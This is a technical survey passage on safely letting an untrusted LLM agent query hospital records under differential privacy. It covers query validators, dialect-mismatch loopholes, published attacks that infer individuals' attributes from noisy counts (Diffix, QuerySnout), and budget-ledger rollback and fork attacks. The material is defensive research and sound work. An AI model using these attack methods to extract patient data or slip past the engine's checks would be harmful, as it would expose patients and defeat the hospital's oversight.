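The semantic-layer approach has been tested mainly as a way to get correct answers. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) describes a system for an insurance database in which a model may interpret the question but may not write SQL. Queries on such databases often run without error but return the wrong number. For instance, one table links people to policies both as holders and as selling agents, so a query that doesn't specify the role mixes the two.

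The model first quotes the relevant words of the question. Software matches them to defined concepts and finds the permitted routes between them, each with a label such as "Policy>PolicyAmount#4". The model reads the descriptions, picks a route and submits a plan made only of labels and names that the software has returned. It cannot name a table or write a join condition. The engine reviews the plan, compiles it into SQL and checks the result. If the engine refuses, the model can try once more, and it receives the reason for the refusal but none of the earlier conversation.

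Ai compared this bounded system with direct generation, in which the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote SQL from the table definitions. Each system ran three times on each of 38 questions. The bounded system was right all three times on 37 questions, and direct generation on 21. Over its 114 runs, the bounded system refused once and never returned a wrong answer, while direct generation returned 29 wrong answers and never refused. With two other models, the bounded system was right all three times on 36 and 35 questions.

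Part of the gain surely comes from the hand-written definitions, which only the bounded system received. Ai also developed the compiler while looking at the benchmark, and excluded six questions after seeing results. With those included, the score was 38 of 44 against 22. A semantic layer also limits which questions the system can answer. Ai cites a 2026 study by dbt, a company that sells a semantic layer. In that study, the layer answered the questions within its definitions and none outside them, and scored 72.7% overall against 64.5% for direct SQL.

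None of this protects patients, because the system returns exact answers. A privacy engine could borrow the design with several changes. Ai's software leaks information by looking up values in the database while the model is still planning. Each link between concepts records whether it can multiply rows, which is enough to prevent double counting, but calculating a sensitivity bound requires knowing by how much. Ai's checker also allows a query when it cannot determine whether the query breaks a rule, and a privacy validator would have to reject it.

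### Constrained decoding

A model writes a query one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that could not lead to a valid query, and the model chooses among the rest. PICARD, a 2021 system by Scholak and colleagues, is the best-known early example for SQL. According to Ai, PICARD parses the query as the model writes it and rejects continuations that the parser cannot accept.

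If constrained decoding used a grammar for the hospital's language, the model could not produce a nested query. The validator would then reject fewer proposals, which would mean fewer retries and a faster answer. Constrained decoding was also the most reliable repair in the tests by Miyamoto and colleagues.

Constrained decoding can't replace the validator, because it runs alongside the model, outside the trust boundary. The engine receives only a finished proposal and can't verify whether a constrained decoder produced it. An attacker with access to the engine's interface can send a proposal without using the model. Some rules are also hard to express as limits on the next token. For example, whether a join is permitted may depend on which table an alias refers to, and the query may define the alias only later. Ai's system restricts the plan to a list of permitted names, but its engine still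 checks the submitted plan from scratch.

The list of permitted tokens must come from public information, because a list of drug names taken from the patients' records would leak information in the same way as value lookup.

### An accepted proposal and a rejected one

Suppose the hospital has chosen a subset of SQL, and the model proposes the query from the first section:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id)
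FROM prescriptions
WHERE age > 60 AND drug = 'X' AND year = 2025;
```

The validator first parses the text into a tree, which here has one aggregate, one table and three conditions. It rejects text it cannot parse completely and any proposal with more than one statement.

Next it binds names, matching each name in the tree to an entry in the schema. "prescriptions" is a table this analyst may query, and "patient_id" is the column the hospital has marked as the privacy unit. Age and year are whole numbers and drug is text, so all three comparisons make sense.

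The validator then checks the query against the rules. The only output is an aggregate, a count of distinct patients, so each patient adds at most 1. Every condition compares a value in a row with a constant, so one patient's data cannot affect whether another patient is counted. The query contains no join, function or nested query. The validator accepts it, and the engine assigns a sensitivity of 1. The result would have been the same if the model had written 2024 by mistake, because the validator does not check whether a query answers the analyst's question.

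Now suppose the analyst asks which drugs older patients receive on busy wards, and the model proposes this:

```sql
SELECT p.drug, COUNT(*)
FROM prescriptions p JOIN admissions a ON p.ward = a.ward
WHERE p.age > 60
GROUP BY p.drug;
```

The query parses, and every name in it matches the schema. It fails the rule checks because it joins on the ward instead of the patient number. On a ward with 300 admissions, one patient's twelve prescriptions produce 3,600 joined rows, and the schema doesn't limit how many admissions a ward can have. COUNT(*) counts all of those rows, so the query has no sensitivity bound. The query breaks another rule by grouping on drug names taken from the data instead of a public list.

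The validator can safely return these reasons to the model, which can then rewrite the query to join on the patient number, count distinct patients and use a list of drugs from the national catalogue. One patient may still appear under several drugs, and the engine has to limit or account for this repetition before it adds noise.

### When the validator and the database disagree

Validating a query gives little protection if the database then runs a different one. SQL has many dialects, and a query interface often uses a different dialect from the database behind it, so the query has to be translated. *QueryCheetah* (Stevanoski, Cretu and de Montjoye, 2024) mentions this step but leaves it out of its analysis for simplicity.

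MySQL, for example, executes the text inside comments that begin with an exclamation mark, whereas most other databases skip comments. A validator built on a general-purpose parser could parse a query as a harmless count while MySQL ran whatever the comment contained.

Some differences only make the answer wrong. When Ai moved the insurance benchmark to SQLite, two queries that calculate ratios gave wrong results because SQLite drops the fraction when it divides whole numbers. In one of the hospital's filters, the same error would select the wrong patients, but the noise would still be large enough, because a filter on a patient's own row has a factor of 1 regardless of its condition. But if the two programs interpret a join, a cap or the counted column differently, the noise could be far too small.

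The engine can avoid most of this by parsing the model's text, discarding it, and generating new SQL from the checked tree in the database's own dialect. This removes comments and odd spellings. DPella's compiler works this way and produces separate SQL for SQLite and PostgreSQL.

The hospital then also has to trust the software that writes the SQL. One of DPella's published translations sums a column from a subquery that it never defines. A database would reject that query, so no data would leak, but if a translation used the wrong table or noise scale, the error might go unnoticed.

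### Why a restricted language is not enough

The validator would accept both queries in the two-count attack. A narrow query language makes sensitivity computable, but someone can still combine the answers to learn about one patient if the answers are exact or their noise isn't scaled to the sensitivity.

Diffix is the best-studied example. The startup Aircloak and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems developed it as a practical alternative to differential privacy, with little noise and no limit on the number of queries. It withholds counts below a threshold of about four people and gives a repeated query the same noise each time, so averaging the answers does not remove the noise. *Diffix-Birch* (2018), the designers' account of an early version, explains that each condition in a query adds two noise values. The first depends only on the condition and is meant to stop averaging.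 The second also depends on which people match the query and is meant to stop an analyst from learning about someone by subtracting one answer from another.

*When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) showed that the noise's dependence on the data can reveal whether a person matches a query. The attacker sends two queries that are identical except that the second has an extra condition excluding only the target. If the target didn't match the first query, both queries select the same people, and most of the noise cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. If the target did match, less of the noise cancels. With five shared conditions, the difference between the answers has a variance of 2 in the first case and 12 in the second. Calibrated Laplace noise has the same distribution whoever matches, so it doesn't reveal whether the target did.

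The stronger attack adds redundant conditions to a query, which change the noise but not the set of people the query matches. On four datasets, it correctly inferred a secret attribute for 87% to 97% of the people tested. A version that needed at most 32 queries per person could target 55% of people, and it was right for 91.7% of them.

Aircloak acknowledged the first attack by Gadotti and colleagues but replied that real datasets rarely meet its assumptions. The researchers disagreed, and their stronger attack queries the system to check whether its assumptions hold. Aircloak then proposed deleting conditions that have little effect on the result. In their conference talk *When the Signal is in the Noise*, Gadotti and Rocher (2019) objected that this left the core weakness in place and might add another, because the choice of which conditions to delete would depend on the data.

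To its credit, Aircloak had invited attacks. Francis (2018) set out how the company would pay people who broke the system's anonymity between December 2017 and May 2018 in *Procedures and Rules for Phase 1 of the Diffix Bounty Program*. Cohen and Nissim (2018) reported a successful reconstruction attack under that programme in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*. Such an attack treats many noisy counts as constraints on the individual values and solves for them.

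Diffix accepted fairly rich SQL, and Gadotti and colleagues suggested restricting the set of conditions as one possible defence. Later work shows that this restriction achieves little on its own. *QuerySnout* (Creţu, Cully and Houssiau, 2022) uses only count queries with at most one "equal to" or "not equal to" condition per attribute. Its software searches for attacks automatically, so no expert has to study the target system. It starts with 100 random lists of 100 queries each, scores each list by training a simple classifier to guess the secret attribute from the answers on simulated datasets, then repeatedly alters the best lists and scores them again.

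The attacks QuerySnout found against Diffix were right 78% to 80% of the time on three datasets, compared with 73% to 77% for the best attack designed by hand and 50% for random guessing. When the attacker already knew everything in the database except the one attribute, accuracy was 88% to 92%. Against a simplified version of TableBuilder, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' tool for census tables, an attacker without that knowledge was right about 85% of the time.

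The differential privacy bound also limits such a search, but it doesn't help much unless the budget is small. At a total ε of 5, Creţu and colleagues found attacks on noisy counts that came close to the best possible accuracy.

Stevanoski and colleagues made the search 18 times faster and tested it against Diffix's later defences. On two census datasets, those defences lowered the accuracy of existing attacks from about 80% to 73%, but a search that adapted to them recovered about two percentage points. On insurance data, the defences made almost no difference. A richer query language, which allowed ranges and sets of values, raised the attack's accuracy on the insurance data from 82.8% to 85.4% and barely changed it on the census datasets.

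The designers eventually cut the language much further. *Diffix Elm* (Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with no WHERE clause, so analysts can only count rows by category. Stevanoski and colleagues point out that all known attacks relied on conditions, but that removing conditions makes the system far less useful. Francis and colleagues rank Elm's protection below that of differential privacy with a low epsilon, but argue that the gap matters only against attackers with very rare prior knowledge, and that analysts gain better accuracy and unlimited queries in return.

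That may be a reasonable trade for an office that publishes simple tables. But the evidence for Elm's safety is mainly tests against attacks its designers knew about, and a hospital that admits an untrusted agent cannot know what the agent's controller already knows about the patients.

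## From an accepted query to a noisy answer

Once the validator accepts a query, the engine has to enforce the sensitivity used to set the noise level. A count of distinct patients needs no extra work, but a total of hospital bills does, because a patient can have many bills and the schema doesn't limit their size. The engine therefore limits the number of rows per patient, clips large values, sums what is left, adds noise and releases the result.

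### Limiting what one patient can add

Suppose the analyst asks how much the hospital billed in 2025. The engine could keep at most twelve bills per patient and count any bill above $2,000 as $2,000. Limiting the rows is called contribution bounding, and limiting the values is called clipping. Together they give a sensitivity of 12 × $2,000, or $24,000. The engine could instead add up each patient's bills and then clip each total at $10,000, which gives a sensitivity of $10,000.

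The engine has to choose separately for each patient which rows to keep, for example by picking twelve of her bills at random. If it instead kept the first 50,000 rows of the whole table, removing a patient with many bills would make room for just as many rows from other patients.

The PhD thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* reports that earlier query engines assumed each person had at most one record, so they gave weaker protection than advertised on many real datasets. PINQ and Flex, for example, cannot enforce a limit on the number of records per person. If someone sets the sensitivity too low in either system, the answers may not be differentially private, according to the thesis.

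With each patient's total clipped at $10,000, the engine releases

$$\sum_{p}\min(\text{total}_p,\;10{,}000)+\eta ,$$

where η is Laplace noise of scale 10,000/ε. At ε = 1, the noise stays within 10,000 × ln 20, or about $30,000, in 95% of cases. That is 0.3% of a $10 million total. But for a ward where 20 patients were billed $40,000 between them, it is three quarters of the total, and the answer could easily be $15,000 or $65,000.

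The $30,000 margin doesn't include the error from clipping. If 50 of the hospital's patients were billed $60,000 each, clipping would remove $2.5 million from the total, over 80 times the noise margin. Raising the cap to $60,000 would remove this error but increase the noise margin to $180,000. The higher cap is clearly better for the whole hospital, but it would make the answer for the small ward useless.

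### What the model may suggest

The model can suggest the $10,000 cap, perhaps from a published price list or an earlier noisy answer. The engine applies the cap and calculates the noise from it, so a poor suggestion only makes the answer less accurate. The model can also choose the filters and the grouping columns.

The cap must not come from the exact data. Suppose the engine used the largest patient total as the cap, and one woman owed $900,000 while nobody else owed more than $80,000. Removing her records would cut the noise scale from $900,000 to $80,000. Someone who knew the other bills could then treat an answer that was off by millions of dollars as a clear sign that hers was in the data.

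The model must never set the privacy unit, the budget limits or the source of the random numbers. Research software doesn't always separate these settings from the query. In the demonstration of the DOP-SQL system (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the person who writes the query also chooses ε and the tables to protect, and sees the true result next to the noisy one. This helps show database researchers how the system works, but if an untrusted model wrote the queries, the hospital would have to fix the protected tables, cap ε and hide the true results.

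### Joins and truncation

A join can multiply one patient's rows. If a woman has twelve prescriptions and forty lab tests, joining the two tables on the patient number produces 480 rows about her. Qiu, Xiao and Yang (2026) note in *DP-S4S* that if each record can match up to D others in a join, one person can contribute on the order of D^t results after t joins.

The usual remedy is truncation, which caps each patient's contribution to the joined result at some number τ, so the sensitivity is τ. When each joined row belongs to one patient, the engine can enforce the cap by dropping every patient with more than τ rows.

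Dropping patients who exceed the limit does not work when a row belongs to two patients. *R2T* (Dong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a network, and the same thing can happen in a hospital. Suppose a query counts pairs of patients who shared a room, counting each pair twice, once for each patient. There are 1,000 patients, each of whom shared with exactly 10 others, and the limit τ is 10. Nobody exceeds the limit, so the count is 10,000. Now add one patient who shared with everybody. Each of the others has 11 pairs, so the engine drops them all and the count falls to zero, a change too large for noise of scale 10 to hide.

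R2T uses a repair that other researchers had devised for networks. Instead of dropping patients, the engine gives each joined row k a weight u_k between 0 and 1 and solves

$$Q(\tau)=\max\sum_k u_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{k\in C_j}u_k\le\tau\ \text{ for every patient } j,$$

where C_j is the set of rows that involve patient j. Adding a patient can't lower this maximum, because the old weights still satisfy the limits if the new rows get weight zero. It can't raise the maximum by more than τ either, because deleting the new patient's rows from the best solution removes at most τ and leaves valid weights for everyone else.

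The engine still has to choose τ without looking at the exact data. R2T tries 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to a maximum contribution fixed in advance. If there are L such values, each uses ε/L of the budget, and the engine computes

$$\tilde Q(\tau)=Q(\tau)+\mathrm{Lap}\!\left(\frac{L\tau}{\varepsilon}\right)-L\ln\!\left(\frac{L}{\beta}\right)\frac{\tau}{\varepsilon}.$$

The last term is a penalty that keeps every estimate at or below the true answer with probability at least 1 − β. The engine can therefore release the largest estimate, and picking it is post-processing.

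In a worked example with hand-picked noise values, a network has 9,992 links. The truncated count is 7,222 at τ = 2, 9,888 at τ = 8 and 9,992 at τ = 32. After noise and penalties, the three counts become 7,110, 9,440 and 8,198. R2T releases the largest, 9,440, which is 5.5% too low.

Dong, Fang and colleagues also ran R2T on five real networks at ε = 0.8, counting four kinds of pattern in each. The average error was below 20% in all 20 cases and below 10% in 17. For triangles of mutual friends on the music service Deezer, the average error was 5.6%, compared with 782% for a method that drops people above a limit and calibrates its noise to the data. R2T can be slow on large databases because it solves an optimization problem for every τ. Qiu and colleagues reduce the work by sampling the joined rows, and report similar accuracy on queries that return a single number.

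### Noise fitted to the data

Another approach leaves the joined rows unchanged and fits the noise to the actual database, I. In most databases, no single row affects nearly as many results as the worst case allows. The local sensitivity, LS(I), is the most that changing one row of I could change the query's answer. Setting the noise directly from LS(I) would leak information, because LS(I) can differ greatly between neighbouring databases, as the largest bill did.

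Smooth sensitivity avoids the leak by also considering databases further away. Let LS⁽ᵏ⁾(I) be the highest local sensitivity of any database that differs from I in at most k rows. Then

$$SS(I)=\max_{k\ge 0}\;e^{-\beta k}\,LS^{(k)}(I).$$

(This β controls the smoothing and is unrelated to the β in R2T.) Moving to a neighbouring database shifts k by at most one, so the smooth sensitivity changes by a factor of at most e^β. An engine can therefore safely scale its noise to the smooth sensitivity, provided it draws the noise from a suitable distribution.

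Nobody has a fast way to calculate smooth sensitivity for joins in general, so practical systems use an upper bound. Elastic sensitivity, which Johnson, Near and Song introduced, multiplies the highest frequencies in the individual tables. This assumes that the most common values all match each other, which they rarely do.

*Residual Sensitivity for Differentially Private Multi-Way Joins* (Dong and Yi, 2021) presents residual sensitivity, which takes into account which values actually match. The method leaves out one private table, joins the others, and finds the largest number of joined rows that a single row of the missing table could match. In a small example, changing one row currently affects at most 4 results, and at most 2k + 4 after k changes. With β = 0.1, the largest value of e^(−0.1k)(2k + 4) is about 9, at k = 8. The paper's δ = 0 version multiplies that maximum by 10/ε, so at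 ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 90, compared with the 4 results that one row can currently affect.

Dong and Yi compared the two bounds on TPC-H, a standard benchmark that simulates a wholesaler's customers, orders and suppliers. One query joined six tables and had a true count of 239,917. Residual sensitivity ranged from 49 to 51,800 depending on β, while elastic sensitivity was never below 175 million. Residual sensitivity took about seven times as long to calculate.

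A second paper by Dong and Yi, *A Nearly Instance-optimal Differentially Private Mechanism for Conjunctive Queries* (2021), extends the method to queries that join a table to itself. It also proves that, for joins without projection, the error is within a constant factor of the lowest that any method can guarantee on all databases close to the actual one.

These results apply when the protected unit is a single row. Sadia and colleagues also define neighbours by single rows, and use residual sensitivity for joins. Protecting a whole patient is harder, because a neighbouring database might contain one more patient with as many linked rows as the rules allow. Local sensitivity then equals the worst case on every database, so smoothing cannot lower it. Dong, Fang and colleagues conclude that no such bound improves on plain worst-case noise when linked rows count as one person's data. The hospital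 protects whole patients, so it should use truncation.

### Group labels

If the analyst asks for a count of patients by diagnosis, adding noise to the counts is not enough. Listing a disease that only one woman has would reveal that her records are in the database, just as listing a rare zip code would.

The simplest solution is a public list of labels, as in PINQ. The model could write the list from general knowledge, because it has never seen the records. In *Experiments & Analysis of Privacy-Preserving SQL Query Sanitization Systems*, Ecoffet, Rehn-Sonigo and colleagues (2025) distinguish between fixed sets of labels, such as days of the week, and open-ended sets, which a new record can add to. They note that Flex reads its labels from the database, which is safe only if nobody's data can create a new label.

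For open-ended labels, the engine can release a group only if its noisy count of patients exceeds a threshold. Suppose each patient appears in one group. A group that contains only the woman has a true count of 1, and with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, the chance that it passes a threshold t is ½e^(−ε(t−1)). Setting this equal to δ gives

$$t=1+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{2\delta}.$$

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the threshold is about 14. If each patient can appear in five groups, the noise has to be five times as large and there are five chances to leak, so the threshold rises to about 75. The engine therefore has to limit how many groups each patient appears in. Even then, analysts will seldom see results for rare diseases unless those diseases are on a public list.

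Many organizations also forbid publishing groups with fewer than, say, ten people. This rule alone leaks information when applied to exact counts. If the woman is the tenth patient in a group, the group's label appears if and only if her data is included.

### DPSQL+

*DPSQL+* (Matsumoto, Takakura and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these steps in an open-source library for SQL queries. The library protects all of each person's records and enforces a minimum group size. Its validator and accountant have the same roles as the hospital's. Its backend takes data from Spark SQL, SQLite or DuckDB, limits contributions, applies the thresholds and adds the noise. A fourth component coordinates the other three and updates the budget before any result leaves the system.

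The schema must name a privacy unit column, such as a user number. The validator allows only aggregates in the outermost SELECT and prohibits nested queries in the FROM clause. An analyst who needs several steps must name each one in a WITH clause at the start, which makes the query easier to analyse.

DPSQL+ limits contributions twice, a strategy taken from an earlier system, Plume. Suppose each patient may count towards three drugs, and a woman takes eight, most of them rare. If the software chose three at random and then removed the groups below the threshold, it might discard all three, and she would count towards nothing. DPSQL+ applies one limit before the threshold and another after it, so that patients don't use up their allowance on groups that the threshold removes.

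DPSQL+ enforces the minimum group size with double thresholding, which releases a group only if its exact count is at least k and its noisy count exceeds a threshold τ. A group with exactly k people disappears if one of them leaves, so τ has to be high enough that the noisy count of such a group almost never exceeds it. With Laplace noise, one group per patient, ε = 1, δ = one in a million and k = 10, τ would be about 23.

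DPSQL+ uses Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve and requires a positive δ. A patient who appears in nine groups changes nine counts by 1 each. Laplace noise has to grow with the sum of those changes, 9, while Gaussian noise grows with the square root of the sum of their squares, 3. Gaussian noise also allows a tighter bound on the total privacy loss over many queries. For variances and covariances, DPSQL+ replaces noisy sums of squares, which can be very inaccurate, with a special estimator.

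Matsumoto and colleagues compared DPSQL+ with two other open-source tools, Qrlew and SmartNoise SQL, on TPC-H data. They ran ten kinds of query 25 times each at several values of ε, with each customer as the privacy unit.

- **Counts, sums and averages:** DPSQL+ was about as accurate as Qrlew. SmartNoise SQL was slightly better, probably because it uses Laplace noise, which often suits single queries.
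- **Variances and covariances:** DPSQL+ had the lowest error throughout.
- **Joins:** DPSQL+ was more accurate than Qrlew, and SmartNoise SQL could not run the queries. At ε = 0.1, the researchers left out the grouped join because the threshold removed groups.
- **Number of queries:** DPSQL+ could answer more queries than SmartNoise SQL within the same total budget.

All three tools probably looked more accurate than they would in practice, because the researchers took the clipping bounds from the true minimum and maximum of the data. They acknowledge that a real deployment would usually have to estimate these bounds privately. They also set the minimum group size to 1, so the experiments don't measure how much a higher minimum would reduce accuracy.

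The most serious limitation for a hospital is that DPSQL+ doesn't save its budget records when it shuts down, so the hospital would have to store them elsewhere. DPSQL+ uses a library designed to avoid rounding flaws in the noise, but doesn't protect against leaks through running time or number overflows. Enforcing the contribution limits also slows queries.

### Where to put the privacy software

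Matsumoto and colleagues sort systems like theirs into three designs:

| Design | How it works | Advantage | Drawback | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query rewriting | Software turns the query into a private version, which the database runs | Works with existing databases | Can't see how the database runs the query, so it tends to overestimate sensitivity | Qrlew, Chorus |
| Engine integration | The privacy software is part of one database system | Can be fast and closely optimized | Hard to move to another database | DOP-SQL, Google's ZetaSQL-DP |
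| Proxy | A separate layer between the analyst and the database handles every query | Easier to connect to several databases | May accept only simple SQL if the database does the aggregation | DPSQL+, SmartNoise SQL |

The boundaries between these categories are loose. Ecoffet and colleagues use only two and class Qrlew as a proxy. Yu and colleagues built DOP-SQL on PostgreSQL but say it can work with any standard SQL database.

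The hospital must trust every component that sees exact data or produces the noise. Qrlew relies on the database to generate the noise, so a flaw in how the database generates random numbers could break the privacy guarantee. For a query asking for the total quantity of goods sold, DOP-SQL rewrites the query to join each item to its order and customer. The database returns every quantity with a customer number, and DOP-SQL's privacy component calculates the noisy total. That component and its temporary files therefore need the same protection as the database.

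The method DOP-SQL uses depends on the query. For example, it uses R2T for counts and sums that join a table to itself, and a different method for maximums. It can also protect several kinds of people at once, such as customers and suppliers, or a hospital's patients and staff.

Ecoffet and colleagues tested Chorus, Qrlew and DOP-SQL on TPC-H's 22 standard queries. DOP-SQL could answer only one, and the other two systems could answer none. Nine of the remaining queries contained subqueries, which none of the systems supported. The researchers excluded ten more because they "return raw personal data", but this seems too strict, since TPC-H's sixth query is a single filtered sum. Even so, the result suggests that a model trained on ordinary SQL would often write queries that these systems reject.

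In a test of nine simpler queries, Chorus had the lowest errors, but it could only answer counting queries. It also protects single rows, which generally needs less noise than protecting a whole person. Qrlew took about ten seconds for every query, while DOP-SQL took about one second for simple queries and much longer for joins and grouped results. Qrlew and DOP-SQL both returned very inaccurate answers when a query included a join.

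Yu and colleagues list distinct counts among DOP-SQL's features, but Ecoffet and colleagues found that both DOP-SQL and Qrlew ignored DISTINCT and counted duplicates. For the hospital's original query, they would count prescriptions instead of patients. The noise might still be large enough to protect everyone, but the analyst would get an answer to a different question. Before using such a system, the hospital should run each permitted type of query on invented records with known answers.

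## The privacy budget when agents ask many questions

The hospital's total budget of ε = 5 allows ten queries at ε = 0.5 each. A human analyst might spread those over weeks, but an agent could use them all within a second, before anyone has read the first answer.

*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025), a paper on redesigning databases for agents, estimates that a single agent could in theory send hundreds or thousands of requests a second. Agents that have to explain a fall in coffee bean profits, for instance, try many queries in sequence and in parallel, and many of these are probably wasteful. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) describes agents that send hundreds of small probes at once to find out which tables a database has.

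The hospital's schema is public, so probes for table and column names use none of the privacy budget. But a probe that counts patients uses as much of the budget as a serious question with the same ε. The accounting also has to allow for the agent choosing each query, and perhaps its ε, based on earlier answers.

### Privacy filters

Older composition theorems let an analyst choose each query after seeing the previous answers, but they require the number of queries and the ε of each one to be fixed in advance. Rogers and colleagues give a short program that violates this requirement. It runs noisy count queries until one count exceeds a threshold, so the number of queries can't be known beforehand. Agents behave similarly, since they stop when the answers seem to show a result.

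Rogers and colleagues define two tools for this situation. A privacy filter is a stopping rule for a limit (ε_g, δ_g) that the hospital sets in advance. Before each query, the filter takes the parameters of all queries so far, including the new one, and returns "continue" or "halt". Write L for the privacy loss of a transcript t, the logarithm of Pr[T(D) = t] / Pr[T(D′) = t]. The filter is valid if, whatever strategy the agent follows,

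$$\Pr\big[\,|L|>\varepsilon_g \ \text{ and the filter returns "continue"}\,\big]\le\delta_g .$$

A privacy odometer has no preset limit. It gives a running upper bound on the loss so far.

Adding up the epsilons, as the hospital's accountant does, gives both a valid filter and a valid odometer. Tighter theorems need more care because they rely on the losses from different answers partly cancelling. Some answers are more likely with the woman's data and others are less likely, but an agent that decides when to stop could stop just after a run of answers that are all more likely, or all less likely. Rogers and colleagues showed that one can't directly put the ε values such an agent chose into the "advanced" composition theorem, the standard tighter bound.

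They constructed a valid filter with the same rate of growth, but its constants were too large for practical use. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, gave a filter that matches advanced composition, including its constants. Odometer bounds are still larger by a small factor, because they have to hold no matter when the agent stops. The hospital has a fixed limit, so it needs only a filter.

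### A hundred queries at ε = 0.1

If an agent asks for 100 counts at ε = 0.1 each, basic composition gives a total ε of 100 × 0.1 = 10, twice the hospital's budget.

The filter by Whitehouse and colleagues uses a different unit, ρ, from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). Where ordinary differential privacy limits the ratio of probabilities for every output, zCDP limits a kind of average of that ratio, the Rényi divergence:

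$$D_\lambda(P\|Q)=\frac{1}{\lambda-1}\ln\sum_y P(y)\,r(y)^{\lambda-1},\qquad r(y)=P(y)/Q(y).$$

The sum runs over all possible outputs y and becomes an integral for continuous noise. A mechanism M satisfies ρ-zCDP if D_λ(M(D)‖M(D′)) ≤ ρλ for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every order λ > 1.

1. Convert each query. An ε-DP answer satisfies zCDP with ρ = ε²/2, which here is 0.1²/2 = 0.005.
2. Add up the ρ values: 100 × 0.005 = 0.5.
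3. Convert the total back to ε, with δ = 10⁻⁶:

$$\varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)}=0.5+2\sqrt{0.5\times 13.82}\approx 0.5+5.26=5.76 .$$

To get the lower total, the hospital accepts a δ of one in a million instead of zero. The method helps only with long sequences. At ε = 0.1, plain addition gives the lower total for up to 30 queries.

With a limit of ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the filter allows a total ρ of 0.385. That is enough for 77 queries at ε = 0.1, compared with 50 under plain addition. The agent may also vary ε as it goes, but each query uses budget in proportion to ε², so one query at 0.3 uses as much as nine at 0.1.

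Gaussian noise fits this accounting better than Laplace noise. For a count of patients, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 uses the same ρ = 0.005 of the privacy budget, but its 95% margin is about 20, compared with 30 for Laplace noise.

Better accounting still can't make a hundred accurate answers safe. The earlier limit on guessing showed that a total ε of 5 leaves the woman almost unprotected. To keep the total for 100 counts down to ε = 1, the engine would need Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 53. Each count would then have a margin of error of about 105, which is about a quarter of the true count of 412.

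### Interleaved sessions

An agent may have several analyses open at once and use the results of one to guide another. If every query gets a single answer with fresh noise, the filter already covers this case, because the queries still reach the accountant in some order.

The harder case is a session in which the engine keeps a secret value between answers. In the sparse vector technique, for example, the engine draws a noisy threshold, compares a series of counts with it, and reports only whether each count is above it. The session's ε can stay fixed no matter how many counts fall below the threshold. An agent with two such sessions open could use answers from the first to choose its questions in the second, then go back to the first.

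Vadhan and Wang (2021), in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, first studied this problem and proved that interleaving sessions does not increase the total privacy loss when every session has δ = 0. Haney, Shoemate and colleagues (2023), in *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters*, also let the agent open new sessions as it goes, with an ε that depends on earlier answers. They proved that every valid (ε, δ) filter for single answers is also valid for interleaved sessions. For any fixed pair of neighbouring datasets, a single private answer followed by post-processing can reproduce a whole session, so the proof only has to handle the composition of single answers.

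The filter in this theorem subtracts a session's full ε from the privacy budget when the session opens, so if an agent opens ten sessions and abandons nine, the budget still falls by the full ε of all ten.

### The ledger protocol

These theorems assume that the ledger is correct. Suppose 4.5 of the hospital's 5 is gone and an agent sends two queries at ε = 0.5 at the same moment. If the engine checks both against 4.5 before it records either, it will answer both, and the total will reach 5.5. A safe engine handles each query in four steps:

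1. **Reserve.** In one indivisible operation, the accountant checks the limit and adds the query's ε to the total, along with a request number.
2. **Run.** The engine computes the noisy answer.
3. **Commit.** The engine saves the answer next to the reservation in permanent storage.
4. **Release.** Only now does the engine send the answer out.

If the system crashes before the commit, nobody has seen an answer, so the engine can run the query again under the same reservation. The engine should not automatically return the reserved ε to the budget, because a query that fails only when a certain patient's record is present would then let an attacker learn whether the record is there without using any of the budget.

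If the crash comes after the commit, the engine sends the saved answer again. Computing a new one would draw fresh noise, and the agent could average the two answers even though only one was counted against the privacy budget.

*Elephants Do Not Forget* (Jin, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) presents ElephantDP, a system for a data owner who does not trust the cloud provider. The privacy code runs in a protected area of the processor, but the provider can still restart it with an old copy of the ledger (a rollback attack) or run two copies of the code from the same ledger (a fork attack). ElephantDP saves the updated budget and the latest answer before releasing anything.

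ElephantDP keeps the ledger's current state in a separate trusted module, which numbers the states and accepts an update only if its number is one higher than the last. If two copies start from the same state, only one can record the next query. Queries took 1.1 to 3.2 times as long as in an insecure version.

A hospital that trusts its own servers can cause the same failures by accident. Restoring last night's backup rolls the ledger back, and copying the database for a test forks the ledger. Snowflake's *Getting started with differential privacy*, a tutorial from a cloud database company, advises keeping the privacy policy in a separate database, because cloning a database that contains the policy creates unsynchronized copies.

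An ordinary crash would erase many research systems' record of how much privacy budget has been used. Of the nine earlier systems that Jin and colleagues compared, only PySyft kept this record in permanent storage. DPSQL+ also loses its record at shutdown.

Agents retry often, and every retry that draws fresh noise has to count against the privacy budget. For agents that learn from a user's history, *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) fixes the maximum number of private calls in advance and counts every call, including retries. In its example, four candidate prompts with up to eight attempts each give a maximum of 32 calls. Each call uses ε = 0.025, for a total of 0.8. The agent stops at the cap even if it hasn't finished.

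The engine can also reuse saved answers for repeated questions. Reusing an answer is post-processing, so it uses no additional privacy budget, even if a different agent asks. The engine generates its SQL from the checked query, so it can recognize repeats that differ only in spelling or in the order of conditions. If an agent disguises a repeat well enough, the engine adds fresh noise and uses more budget. Once the data changes, the saved answer may be out of date, and a new one uses budget again.

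### Refreshing the budget

Snowflake sells differential privacy as a feature of its database. An administrator limits the cumulative privacy loss and the loss from each aggregate, such as a count or a sum. The cumulative limit applies to a user or a group of users, and once they reach it, their queries fail until the budget resets. The budget resets every week by default, according to Snowflake's *Working with privacy budgets*.

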